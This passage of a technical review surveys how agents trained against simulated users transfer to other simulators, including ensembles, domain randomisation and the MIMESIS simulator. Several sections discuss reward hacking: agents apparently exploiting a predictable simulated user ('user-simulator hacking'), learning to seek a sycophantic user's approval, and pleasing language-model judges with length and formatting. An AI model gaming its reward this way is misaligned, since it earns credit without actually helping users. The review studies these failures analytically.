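The simulators and people disagreed about whether training with the basic simulator had helped. The agent trained with it scored about 12 points higher than the untrained model with both fine-tuned simulators, neither of which it had trained with. By the usual standard, this is good evidence that an agent has learned something general. Yet people chose it no more often than the untrained model. People can notice differences of this size, since they clearly preferred one trained agent to the other when it led by 9.8 points.

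The judges may explain why the table correctly predicted only one of the two human comparisons. Language models graded the cross-simulator test, as they had in training. Suh and colleagues write that they used different judges for training and testing, but different models can give higher grades for the same qualities, such as thoroughness and neat formatting. An agent that learns to produce these qualities gets higher grades whoever plays the user. Both trained agents had the same opportunity to learn this. If they learned it equally well, the advantage cancels out when they are compared with each other, but not when either is compared with the untrained agent.

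Some of the participants' comments fit this explanation. Participants liked the agent trained with the basic simulator for its complete drafts and clean structure, but often found its writing stiff and too full of bullet points. One person who preferred the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator wrote that the other "sounds more generic and repetitive". Language-model judges tend to reward long answers, which may not suit someone who wants a short blog post.

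The WildBench results point the same way but are less clear. With three judges not used in training, the agent trained with the basic simulator had a modest advantage over the untrained agent, winning 55.4% of the time (confidence interval 52.7% to 58.1%). The interval for the human result ends at 54.9%, so it narrowly excludes an advantage of that size but allows a slightly smaller one. Some of the improvement may be real but too small for the human study to detect. It may also have come on tasks that the participants didn't try, because the cross-simulator test covered all kinds of WildChat requests and the human study covered only writing.

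The study's design may also have hidden some of the differences between agents. Since the conversation continued from whichever answer the participant preferred, each agent partly worked from a history that the other had written. An agent that would have confused the user on its own could recover when the participant preferred the other agent's answer. Participants also saw only one of the three role-play-trained agents, the weakest. With the fine-tuned simulator, the agent trained with personas scored 7.4 points higher than that one, and nobody has checked whether people would notice the difference.

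### The same user at two temperatures

The simulators in Suh and colleagues' experiments differed in several ways at once. *LOGIGEN* includes a narrower experiment in which the training simulators differed only in how random their replies were. The agent, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, learned customer-service tasks that required it to change a database correctly without breaking the company's rules. The reward depends on the state of the database, so pleasing a judge can't explain the results.

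DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in training, at a temperature of 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. A language model picks each word or piece of a word at random, and some options are more probable than others. A temperature of T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the simulator would answer "yes" with probability 0.6 and "I think so" with probability 0.4 at a temperature of 1.0, it would say "yes" 98% of the time at 0.1, because the ratio between the two probabilities grows from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

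During training, the agent with the low-temperature user earned higher rewards and improved faster. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-bench, once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user and once with GPT-4.1. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the low-temperature agent kept its high scores to the end of training. With GPT-4.1, its scores rose and then fell, and on the retail tasks they dropped sharply after peaking at about 600 to 700 training steps. The agent trained with a user at a temperature of 1.0 held steady or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent.

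*LOGIGEN* presents these results only as curves, without exact scores, so the transfer loss can't be calculated. The agent's scores on τ²-bench fell only when the user changed, whereas they should have fallen with both users if the agent had merely memorised its training tasks. This is also a clearer case of overfitting that grows with training than the small decline Kreyssig and colleagues saw with their neural simulator. Suh and colleagues used the version of each agent saved when its reward began to level off, so their table can't show the effect of longer training.

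The researchers call this user-simulator hacking. They suggest that the agent learned to phrase its questions in ways that get extra hints or favourable answers from a predictable user. They infer this from the curves and show no conversation in which the agent does it. The higher training reward isn't strong evidence of hacking, since a user with less random replies may make fewer mistakes when describing its problem. The drop with GPT-4.1 is better evidence that something had gone wrong, but it could also come from unfamiliar situations. For example, an agent that has always heard details in the same order may fail if GPT-4.1 gives them in a different one, even though the agent never exploited the simulator it trained with.

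Reading the conversations from before and after the peak could show whether the agent learned to exploit the simulator. It would be exploitation if the agent had begun to ask leading questions that only DeepSeek-V3.2 answers helpfully. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns of another form, in which a simulated user agrees with the agent's errors and the agent learns to seek approval instead of completing the task. In the *LOGIGEN* experiment, approval alone would earn no reward, but a user who confirms too readily could still let the agent earn reward by taking shortcuts.

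The main results in *LOGIGEN* come from the more random setting, but they use the same user model for training and testing. The best agent, trained and tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, succeeded in 79.5% of the τ²-bench tasks. *LOGIGEN* compares this with 80.0% for GPT-5, which had GPT-4.1 as its user. *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, found that changing the user model can shift an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points on the retail tasks of an earlier version of this benchmark. A comparison between agents with different users therefore can't establish which is better when their scores are this close.

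### When the change of user mattered little

Another experiment found that agents trained with one language model playing the user transferred well to a different one. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, trained Qwen3 agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters on conversational tasks and games, such as planning a trip around someone's preferences or guessing what the user is thinking of. In training, they used the open model Qwen3-32B as the user, because a single run needs about 4 million user replies, which would have been too expensive with a commercial model. For testing, they switched to GPT-4o.

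The trained agents still did well when Qwen3-32B was replaced as the simulated user. Averaged over eight tasks, three of which the agents hadn't trained on, the smaller agent's score rose from 0.29 to 0.53 after all its training. The larger agent reached 0.57, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o in the same role. An agent that had learned only to exploit Qwen3-32B would be unlikely to improve this much with another simulator.

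But GPT-4o wasn't a true held-out simulator, because before the reinforcement learning began, these agents had learned to imitate 1,000 successful conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user. Some of the tasks also leave the user little room to behave differently. In one game, the agent has to work out the story behind a mysterious scene, and the simulated user may only answer "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". Two capable models that know the story will usually give the same answers, so an agent has few habits to exploit.

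Qian and colleagues also trained agents with GPT-4o as the user from the start. In tests with GPT-4o, these agents generally scored higher than those trained with Qwen3-32B, and during training their rewards grew slightly faster and levelled off slightly higher. The researchers say these agents did better because they had adapted to GPT-4o's way of talking during training, and because a stronger simulator teaches more robust skills.

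Testing the agents with Qwen3-32B as the user would help separate the two explanations, but Qian and colleagues did not report that test. The agents trained with GPT-4o should win it too if GPT-4o is the better teacher, but lose if they had only adapted to GPT-4o. With a single test user, their advantage could just mean that the other agents did worse with a user they weren't trained with. Suh and colleagues found that larger role-playing models didn't train better agents, which is a reason to doubt that GPT-4o's strength explains the advantage, though the agents in that study worked on open-ended requests instead of games.

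In a small trial, five doctoral students played the user in two of the games. The agents trained with Qwen3-32B scored higher with the students than with GPT-4o. In the game of guessing what the user is thinking of, the smaller agent scored 0.78 with the students and 0.61 with GPT-4o, and the larger one scored 0.78 and 0.56. The students were told not to give the answer away, but they treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints, for example about roughly when an event had happened. They were easier users than the simulator, so the higher scores don't show how much the agents had overfitted. Measuring that would have required an agent trained with another simulator to play the same games with the same students.

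## Does training against several simulators prevent overfitting?

An agent trained with several simulators gains less from adapting to behavior that only one of them shows. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*. Their best agent, trained with four simulators, succeeded in 94.7% of conversations with three held-out ones. Among agents trained with a single simulator, the best reached 92.3% and the worst 72.3%. Training with several simulators avoided the risk of choosing a bad one, but it was only slightly better than training with the best one. When Liu and colleagues left one important simulator out of the ensemble, the agent failed in almost half of its conversations with that simulator.

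### Randomised physics in robotics

A similar idea is well tested in robotics. A simulated robot arm never has exactly the weight, friction and delays of the real one, and a policy can come to depend on the simulated values. Domain randomisation varies these values at random during training, which discourages the policy from relying on any one set of them.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They then ran the policy on a real arm without any further training. The simulation had 95 random parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the delay between actions. The ranges were wide, and a part could weigh anything from a quarter to four times its normal mass. Training looked for the policy with the best average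 over all these versions of the physics:

p = argmax_p E[J(p; μ)],

where μ is one random draw of the parameters and J is the expected total reward, as before.

A policy without memory that was trained on fixed physics failed in all 10 attempts on the real arm, although it had succeeded in 51% of tests in simulations with random physics. When trained with randomised physics, the same kind of policy succeeded in 67% of 12 real attempts, and a policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28. Memory probably helps because the policy can use the puck's earlier movements to adjust to how slippery it is. A dialogue agent that keeps track of the conversation could adapt to its user in a similar way. For example, if it asked two questions at once and the user answered only one, it might ask one question at a time from then on.

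Success depended heavily on which parameters the researchers randomised. When they kept the delay between actions fixed in training, the success rate of the policy with memory fell from 89% to 29%. It fell to 25% without simulated sensor noise, but only to 64% with fixed masses. Randomising dozens of other parameters did not make up for a missing one that the real arm was sensitive to. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, this is still a limit of the method. The policy adapts only to what the designers chose to vary, so transfer to the real world must be tested separately. The survey also notes that random textures and colours can't correct errors in the physics. In dialogue, varied wording is equally unlikely to correct a simulated user that never refuses or changes its mind.

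The obvious alternative to training against several simulators is to fit one model carefully. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes an experiment in which a policy trained on a single fitted model worked on the real robot, but policies trained on an ensemble of models were more robust to modelling errors.

### From physical parameters to simulated users

Nobody has a comparable list of parameters for a human caller, so dialogue researchers have mostly combined whole simulators instead. With K simulators, training looks for

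p = argmax_p [w₁ J(p; u₁) + … + w_K J(p; u_K)],

where w_k is the share of training conversations that the agent holds with simulator u_k.

These shares can determine what the agent learns. In the earlier booking example, asking for all four details at once was the better policy when fewer than 30% of callers resembled user B, who often hangs up on such a turn. An agent that spent only a fifth of its training with B would therefore learn to ask for everything at once, even though B was in the ensemble.

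Changing the share of training done with each simulator doesn't help with a fault that all the simulators have in common. An agent trained with all three Cambridge simulators from 2005 would probably have avoided the implicit-confirmation exploit, which worked with only one of them, but it would still have learned to ask for four details at once.

### Four ways to use four simulators

Liu and colleagues used the restaurant task and the six simulators that Shi and colleagues had built, three agenda-based and three corpus-based. They added a seventh, a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned to play the user. The training ensemble consisted of the agenda-based simulator with templates, the agenda-based simulator with retrieved sentences, the corpus-based simulator with templates, and the GPT simulator. They used the other three only for testing. They call the framework MUST, for "multiple user simulators",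 and compared four versions of it.

If the simulators in an ensemble are merged, the agent again trains against a single simulator. Liu and colleagues combined 1,400 simulated conversations with 1,310 recorded ones, fine-tuned a new GPT-based simulator on the mixture, and trained the agent with it. The proportions of the mixture are fixed before the agent starts to learn, so the agent can't get extra practice with a kind of user it handles badly.

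Another option is to train with one simulator until the agent stops improving, then move on to the next. The table gives the agent's success rate, in per cent, with each of the four simulators after every stage.

| Stage of training | Agenda, templates | Agenda, retrieval | Corpus, templates | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 97.5 | 54.0 | 98.5 | 78.0 |
| then agenda, retrieval | 97.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 82.5 |
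| then corpus, templates | 95.0 | 59.5 | 97.0 | 80.5 |
| then GPT | 75.5 | 47.5 | 96.0 | 82.0 |

After two stages, the agent did well with every simulator. Training with the corpus-based simulator then cut its success rate with the agenda-based simulator that uses retrieved sentences from 93.0% to 59.5%. Machine-learning researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. It also happened when the training order changed. When an agent started with the retrieval simulator, its success rate with that simulator fell from 90.0% to 65.5% by the end of the fourth stage.

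Uniform sampling avoids forgetting by randomly picking one of the four simulators for each conversation, with equal probability. Liu and colleagues considered this wasteful because the agent masters some simulators quickly and then keeps practising with them. They proposed adaptive sampling, which shifts practice towards the simulators with which the agent still fails.

### How adaptive sampling sets the shares

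Adaptive sampling starts with 40,000 steps of uniform sampling, with one conversation per step. After that, Liu and colleagues pause the training every 2,000 steps and test the agent in 200 conversations with each simulator. Three formulas turn the results into new shares:

x̂ⱼ = x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln t / Tⱼ)

zⱼ = 1 / (x̂ⱼ − τ · min x̄)

pⱼ = zⱼ / (z₁ + … + z_K)

Here x̄ⱼ is the agent's success rate with simulator j, min x̄ is the lowest of these rates, t is the number of steps so far, and Tⱼ is the number of those steps that used simulator j. The smoothing factor τ, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.75, controls how strongly the shares favour the difficult simulators. Until the next test, the agent is paired with simulator j with probability pⱼ.

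Suppose the success rates at step 40,000 are 0.97, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.80, and the agent has used each simulator 10,000 times. The square-root term is √(2 × 10.6 / 10,000) = 0.046 for all four, and τ · min x̄ is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45.

| Success rate x̄ | x̂ | x̂ − 0.45 | z | Share p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1.016 | 0.566 | 1.77 | 15.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.646 | 0.196 | 5.10 | 44.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.946 | 0.496 | 2.02 | 17.7% |
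| 0.80 | 0.846 | 0.396 | 2.53 | 22.1% |

The simulator with the lowest success rate gets almost three times as much practice as the one with the highest. With τ = 0, the shares would be much closer together, at 21%, 32%, 22% and 25%. In the actual experiment, the agenda-based simulator with retrieved sentences was the hardest to learn and got 45.1% of the conversations after the uniform phase.

The square root comes from UCB1, an algorithm for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which slot machine to play next. UCB1 plays the machine with the highest x̂. A rarely played machine has a small Tⱼ and therefore a large bonus, so the gambler eventually tries it again. But Liu and colleagues take the inverse of x̂, which reverses the effect. If the agent in the example had used the first simulator only 2,500 times and the others 12,500 times each, the first simulator's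 share would fall from 15.5% to 14.3%. When the counts are equal, the bonus makes the shares more equal because it adds the same amount to every x̂. The method protects the agent from forgetting mainly by keeping every share above zero.

Liu and colleagues tested a version without the bonus, and the agent learned more slowly. However, that version also dropped the smoothing term and made each share proportional to 1/x̄. In the example, this would reduce the hardest simulator's share from 45% to 33%, so the slower learning may come from too little practice with difficult users.

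Favouring difficult simulators is risky when one of them is broken. Hou and colleagues had a simulated cinema customer that never reached its goal in conversations with a rule-based agent. If the second simulator in the example also had a success rate of 0, its share would rise to 87%, and the agent would spend most of its time with a user that it could not satisfy and could learn little from. The method cannot distinguish a demanding user from a defective one, so developers have to check the simulators before using it.

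### A small gain over the best single simulator

The table shows success rates in per cent, each from 200 conversations. The first four rows are the simulators in the ensemble, and the next three are held out.

| Tested with | Trained: agenda, templates | Trained: agenda, retrieval | Trained: corpus, templates | Trained: GPT | Merged | Uniform | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 97.5 | 96.0 | 30.5 | 60.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
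| Agenda, retrieval | 54.0 | 90.0 | 23.0 | 51.5 | 83.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| Corpus, templates | 98.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| GPT | 78.0 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Agenda, generation | 72.5 | 97.5 | 35.5 | 59.5 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Corpus, retrieval | 92.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Corpus, end-to-end | 77.0 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 92.0 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
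| Held-out average | 80.7 | 92.3 | 72.3 | 81.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 94.7 |

The ensemble is meant to prevent failures like that of the agent trained only with the template version of the corpus-based simulator, which scores 99.0% with that simulator but 30.5% and 23.0% with the two agenda-based ones. The uniform and adaptive agents come within 2 points of the specialist on each of the four training simulators (the first four rows). But both agents trained with all four, so the evidence about overfitting has to come from the held-out simulators.

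There, the adaptive agent averages 94.7%, the uniform agent 93.4% and the merged agent 91.3%. The best single-simulator agent, trained with the agenda-based simulator and retrieved sentences, averages 92.3%. Each average comes from 600 conversations, so chance alone can shift a difference by nearly 3 points, and variation between training runs adds to that. The adaptive agent's 2.4-point lead over the best single-simulator agent is therefore not firmly established, although the ensemble-trained agents also led in a small trial with people.

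On all of Shi and colleagues' test simulators, the single-simulator baselines for the three older simulators have exactly the success rates published in 2019. Liu and colleagues apparently reused those agents or results, so if the ensemble differs only slightly from these baselines, some of the difference could come from training details unrelated to the ensemble.

Nearly all of the adaptive agent's lead comes from the test with the corpus-based end-to-end simulator, where it scores 90.0% and the best overall single-simulator agent scores 82.0%. On the other two held-out simulators, that single-simulator agent is level or one point ahead. The agent trained only with the GPT simulator scores 92.0% on the end-to-end simulator, so the adaptive agent may have done better there because its training ensemble included the GPT simulator, which, like the end-to-end simulator, learned to write its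 own sentences from recorded conversations.

The ensemble's advantage is much larger when the single training simulator is picked at random. The four single-simulator agents average 81.8% on the held-out simulators, 13 points less than the adaptive agent. But a developer with four simulators could train one agent with each and test every agent on all four. This would have given averages of 82.0%, 91.3%, 57.0% and 72.8%, and the agent with the highest average is the one that reached 92.3% on the held-out simulators. This procedure needs four training runs instead of one, but it gets most of the benefit and requires no new method.

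The choice between uniform and adaptive sampling made little difference to final performance. Adaptive sampling was 1.3 points better on the held-out simulators in the main experiment, 0.7 points better with an ensemble of five, and 0.3 points worse with an ensemble of three. Its main advantage is that agents reached their final level in fewer training steps with every ensemble Liu and colleagues tried. Those step counts exclude the regular tests, which add 800 conversations to every 2,000 in training when there are four simulators.

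### What happens when one simulator is missing?

The held-out simulators in the main experiment were fairly similar to the training simulators. One follows the same agenda as two members of the ensemble, and the other two plan with the same kind of network as a third member. The two groups were also not fully separate. Liu and colleagues trained the GPT simulator on 6,000 simulated conversations before fine-tuning it on recorded ones, and 2,000 of the simulated conversations came from the held-out agenda-based simulator.

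In a harder test, the agents were trained with three simulators, leaving out the agenda-based simulator with retrieved sentences. With the omitted simulator, the uniform agent succeeded in 55.0% of conversations and the adaptive agent in 55.5%. An agent trained only with the agenda-based simulator with templates had already reached 54.0%, so the two additional simulators barely helped. The two agenda-based simulators differ only in their sentences, but the agent's policy could depend on particular words, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

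The GPT simulator should have helped, because its first training data included 2,000 conversations with the missing simulator. Apparently it retained too little of that simulator's wording after the later fine-tuning, or the agent needed more examples of it. The ensemble of three did help with the agenda-based simulator that generates its sentences, where the uniform agent scored 82.0% and the agent trained on templates alone scored 72.5%.

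Removing one of the original four simulators hurt performance more than adding a fifth helped. Liu and colleagues added the corpus-based simulator with retrieved sentences, which left two for testing. On those two, agents trained with five simulators averaged 91.8% (uniform) and 92.5% (adaptive), compared with 92.0% and 93.3% for agents trained with four. The fifth simulator probably gave the agents nothing new to learn, because it shared its planning with one of the original four and agents had little trouble with its wording.

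Liu and colleagues also trained agents with eight simulators, four of them GPT models trained on conversations with the agenda-based simulators. Training still worked, but adaptive sampling was only slightly faster than uniform sampling. They suggest that some of the eight were so alike that adaptive sampling used them all almost equally. They report learning curves for this ensemble but no held-out test.

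### An ensemble of copies

Copying one simulator several times is less work than building several good ones. In *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021) did this for agents that handled tasks from the MultiWOZ corpus. They started from a single agenda-based simulator, which they call the expert, and trained several neural networks to imitate it. Each clone learned to predict the expert's next dialogue acts from the user's goal and everything the agent had done so far. The clones were trained on the same conversations and differed only in their random initial weights.

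A clone's mistakes build up over a conversation. If it behaves sensibly in 90% of turns, it will get through five turns without a mistake 59% of the time, but through thirteen, about the average length of a MultiWOZ conversation, only 25% of the time. An agent trained on whole conversations with clones therefore learns partly from simulated users that no longer follow their own goal.

Tang and colleagues' method, I-SEE, uses the clones only in short branches. The agent first holds complete conversations with the expert. The program then picks a random point in one of them, and a randomly chosen clone plays the user for a few turns from there. The agent learns from both the original conversations and the branches. The clones also keep learning from the new conversations with the expert.

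Three settings control the process. The ensemble size E is the number of clones, the branch length H is the maximum number of turns in a branch, and the ratio η is turns with clones divided by turns with the expert. The best combination was E = 5, H = 5 and η = 0.2. At that ratio, the agent has 200 turns with clones for every 1,000 with the expert, which makes 40 branches if all run to full length. When Tang and colleagues increased any of the three settings further, success fell.

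The experiments tested the method with three learning algorithms. PPO and DQN are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, while GDPL also learns a reward function from example conversations. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Algorithm | Expert only | Clones for whole conversations | Clones in short branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 77.9 | 69.0 | 84.5 |
| DQN | 74.4 | 72.1 | 85.2 |
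| GDPL | 86.5 | 72.8 | 93.2 |

With GDPL, unrestricted use of the clones cut success from 86.5% to 72.8%, whereas short branches raised it to 93.2%. More variety evidently doesn't always help, at least when it comes from a model's mistakes. The results followed the same pattern for all three algorithms, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain them.

These results do not measure transfer, however, because Tang and colleagues tested every agent only with the expert simulator, so all the scores are matched scores. They also tuned the three settings on that simulator. The branches probably helped by leading the agent into situations it would rarely have reached with the expert alone, so it was better prepared when they came up. An agent could improve in this way and still depend on the expert's habits as much as before. Testing the same agents with a neural simulator such as GenTUS would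 have shown whether their transfer loss had changed.

The clones are also unlikely to add information about how people behave. A perfect clone would behave exactly like the expert and add nothing to training. Any variety in the ensemble therefore comes from copying errors, which would resemble the ways real callers depart from the agenda only by coincidence.

### What makes an ensemble diverse?

Tang and colleagues measured diversity as the average difference between the clones' choices of dialogue acts, and found that it grew with the size of the ensemble. This growth is hard to interpret because, if clones differ only in their random starting values, the expected difference between any two of them is the same in an ensemble of three as in an ensemble of nine. The measure also doesn't compare the clones with people, so a clone that talked nonsense would raise the diversity score.

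Simulators with different rules, training data or ways of producing sentences are a better source of variety than copies that differ only in random seed or temperature, because each can include behaviour that the others lack. A new seed would hardly have made Shi and colleagues' corpus-based simulators ask more often whether anything else was available, and raising a language model's temperature mostly changes how often it gives each reply.

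Even simulators built on different language models may be close to duplicates. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 language-model simulators with real people from WildChat on coding and writing tasks. For each conversation, a language model described how the user made requests, gave feedback, supplied background and so on. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour, then compared how often real people and each simulator fell into each cluster. The clusters seem to capture real similarities, because fifteen volunteers who saw two descriptions from one cluster and one from another picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time.

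Their main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(c) is the share of real users in cluster c, Q(c) the share of simulated ones and M the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log [P(c)/M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log [Q(c)/M(c)].

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Two matched groups of real users had a divergence of 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the closest simulators, had a divergence of 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing. When Mehri and colleagues compared the simulators with one another, most behaved alike and a few behaved differently. A mixture of two simulators with complementary behaviour was closer to real users than either simulator alone.

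A small example shows why similarity matters. Suppose half of all people state every requirement at the start and half reveal them one at a time. A simulator that only ever does one of these has a divergence of 0.22 from these people (with natural logarithms). An even mixture of the two kinds of simulator has a divergence of 0. If every simulator in the mixture states everything at the start, the divergence stays at 0.22, however many the developer adds.

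By this measure, a mixture is never further from people than its members are on average, but it can be further away than its best member. Adding a poor simulator to a good one can therefore make the training users less realistic. A mixture also can't show behaviour that none of its members show, such as giving up in frustration.

Simulated users that behave more like real ones do not necessarily train better agents. Mehri and colleagues' result concerns how simulated users behave, not how well agents perform after training with the mixture. A rare behaviour hardly affects the divergence between simulated and real users, but it can matter a great deal if it leads the agent to cancel the wrong order.

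### Ensembles of language-model users

Research on users simulated by language models has mostly looked for variety within a single model. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) compares its approach to domain randomisation. It adds a persona to the simulator's prompt, which changes how the simulated user talks but not what the user wants. For example, a persona might tell the user to leave the order number out of the first message. A language model repeatedly rewrites the program that produces the personas, and the method keeps versions whose users resemble real customers and cover a wide range of their behaviour. On retail tasks, real customers wrote 9.2 words per turn, simulated users with these personas wrote 11.4, and the standard simulator wrote 54.6.

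The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, on successful customer-service conversations. One copy trained only on conversations with the standard simulator, and the other on a mixture of conversations with standard users and users with personas. Both used the same amount of data and number of training steps. In tests with four simulators that played sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused customers, the copy trained on the mixture did better, with a relative gain of 17% on retail tasks (which would lift a success rate of 40% to about 47%) and 8% on airline and retail tasks together.

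This is the closest recent work comes to a held-out test of varied language-model users, and the comparison is fair because the amounts of data were equal. But the search for personas started from terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity, which resemble the traits in the test. The agents also learned by imitating successful conversations instead of by trial and error, so they had less opportunity to discover and exploit a simulator's weaknesses. Suh and colleagues did use reinforcement learning with personas, but this recovered only a small part of the transfer loss.

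No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an agent with several language-model user simulators built in different ways and then tested it on a held-out one. Suh and colleagues and *MIMESIS* trained each of their agents with a single simulator, and *LOGIGEN* lists varying the language model that plays the user as future work.

Such an experiment could train an agent with a role-playing simulator, a fine-tuned one and an agenda-driven one, then test it on a fourth, built by another group from other data. The agent would need the same number of training conversations as the agents trained with one simulator, and several training runs, since the advantage Liu and colleagues found was only 2.4 points. The most important comparison would be with the agent trained with whichever of the three simulators did best in a cross-simulator table, because a developer with three simulators can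 always choose that one.

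## Can one better simulator do the work of several?

Developers can improve one simulator to cover more of what real users do, instead of training an agent with several. Researchers at Meta took this approach in *MIMESIS*. In tests with nine simulators that their agent had not trained with, it outscored an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user every time. Two other methods, searching for personas and training a simulator against a detector of simulated users, also produced agents that did better in cross-simulator tests, but by small or uneven margins. None of these studies included an agent trained with several simulators, so the evidence for choosing one instead is indirect.

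### How MIMESIS learns to play the user

MIMESIS is a language model built on Qwen3.5, in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters. It was first trained on 21.2 million examples from 62 datasets to predict a person's next message. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had assembled this corpus for *ODYSSIM*, a project to train models that simulate human behaviour. Suh and colleagues trained their fine-tuned simulator in the same way, but only on WildChat.

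Recorded messages rarely reveal why a person wrote them. The researchers therefore trained the simulator further on ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which people reported their reasons for each message and their reactions to the assistant's replies. The simulator learned to write a private thought before each message, but the agent receives only the message.

ThoughtTrace also supplied a list of difficult user behaviours. GPT-5.6 marked the places where users made the assistant's job harder, then merged its labels into 13 kinds of behaviour. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned, followed by adding requirements after the assistant had made progress and leaving its clarifying questions unanswered.

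The simulator practised these behaviours by reinforcement learning in customer-support scenarios, alongside 23 other simulation tasks. Each scenario assigned it one of the 13 behaviours or, in a third of cases, none. GPT-5.5 judged whether the behaviour occurred (e), whether it came at a suitable point (p), whether the conversation was natural (n) and whether it fitted the facts of the scenario (c). The reward was

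r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5,

and the researchers halved it if the simulated user described its behaviour instead of acting it out. The larger model did this in 41% of its first attempts, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...".

With these weights, a simulated user that contradicts its own scenario (c = 0) but does everything else perfectly still earns 0.9 out of 1. The judge is another weak point. Zhou and colleagues found in *ODYSSIM* that simulators trained on a language model's grades learn tricks that raise the grade. A simulator can therefore overfit to its judge, much as an agent can overfit to its simulator.

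### Nine unfamiliar users

The researchers then froze the larger version of MIMESIS and used it to train an agent, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO. The tasks came from the *UserRL* study by Qian and colleagues. The researchers trained the agent in five environments, including trip planning, customer service and persuasion, and tested it in those and three more. They trained another agent the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user.

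A further agent trained with MIMESIS and also received coaching. After a conversation, a language model reads one of the agent's replies, the simulated user's private thought about it and the user's next message. It then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the agent reads the note and rates each word of the original reply again. If a word had probability p without the note and q with it, its weight in the extra training is

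g = σ(5 [log q − log p]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A word whose probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30 gets a weight of 0.88, and one whose probability falls from 0.30 to 0.20 gets 0.12. These weights teach the agent which parts of a reply helped the user, while the ordinary reward only measures how the task went. The agent has no access to the notes or the thoughts when it talks to users.

The table shows each agent's average score over the eight environments.

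| Tested with | Trained: GPT-5.5 | Trained: MIMESIS | Trained: MIMESIS with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.9 | 31.1 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.3 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 |
| Ditto-8B | 27.6 | 29.8 | 32.1 |
| Osim-8B | 25.7 | 29.3 | 29.7 |
| HumanLM-8B | 27.0 | 30.7 | 32.5 |
| Sotopia-7B | 24.7 | 29.0 | 31.4 |
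| Mean | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |

The untrained agent averages 18.5. Training with GPT-5.5 added 7.6 points, and training with MIMESIS added 11.0. The first five test users are general models, and the other four are simulators that other researchers built. MIMESIS's average advantage over GPT-5.5 is 3.4 points in both groups. The advantage doesn't seem to come from similarity between the training and test simulators. It is close to the average with Osim-8B, which learned from the same corpus as MIMESIS, and more than 4 points with GPT-5.6, where the agent trained with GPT-5.5 might have been expected to do well.

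The nine wins are weaker evidence than nine independent wins would be, because the same two agents took all nine tests. If one of them had a lucky training run, it would probably score higher with every user. The researchers report no error ranges for these scores. The choice of learning algorithm also mattered about as much as the choice of simulator. An agent trained with MIMESIS under a different algorithm, InfoPO, averaged 26.6, barely more than the agent trained with GPT-5.5 under GRPO.

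The advantage also varies between environments. When MIMESIS replaced GPT-5.5 as the training user, the average score over the nine users rose from 6.3 to 20.5 in FunctionGym and from 14.1 to 15.6 in customer service. It stayed at 26.8 in the game of explaining a mysterious scene. Ranks are a useful check because the environments use different scales and the overall averages don't equal a plain mean of the separate scores. Among the five agents in the study, the one trained with GPT-5.5 has an average rank of 3.42, the one trained with MIMESIS 2.15, and the coached one 1.75.

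These results can't show how much either agent overfitted, because this table omits matched scores, meaning each agent's score with the simulator it was trained with. If the agent trained with GPT-5.5 also scores about 26 with GPT-5.5, its raw score doesn't drop, and MIMESIS is simply the better simulator for training. If it scores 35, it has probably either learned habits that work only with GPT-5.5 or benefited from an easier simulated user. Calculating the transfer loss would also require agents trained with the nine test users.

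GPT-5.5 was the only other simulator used for training in the comparison. An agent trained on the same number of conversations, split among GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and Osim-8B, might have matched the one trained with MIMESIS. The researchers also didn't test any of the trained agents with people, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

### How difficult should a simulated user be?

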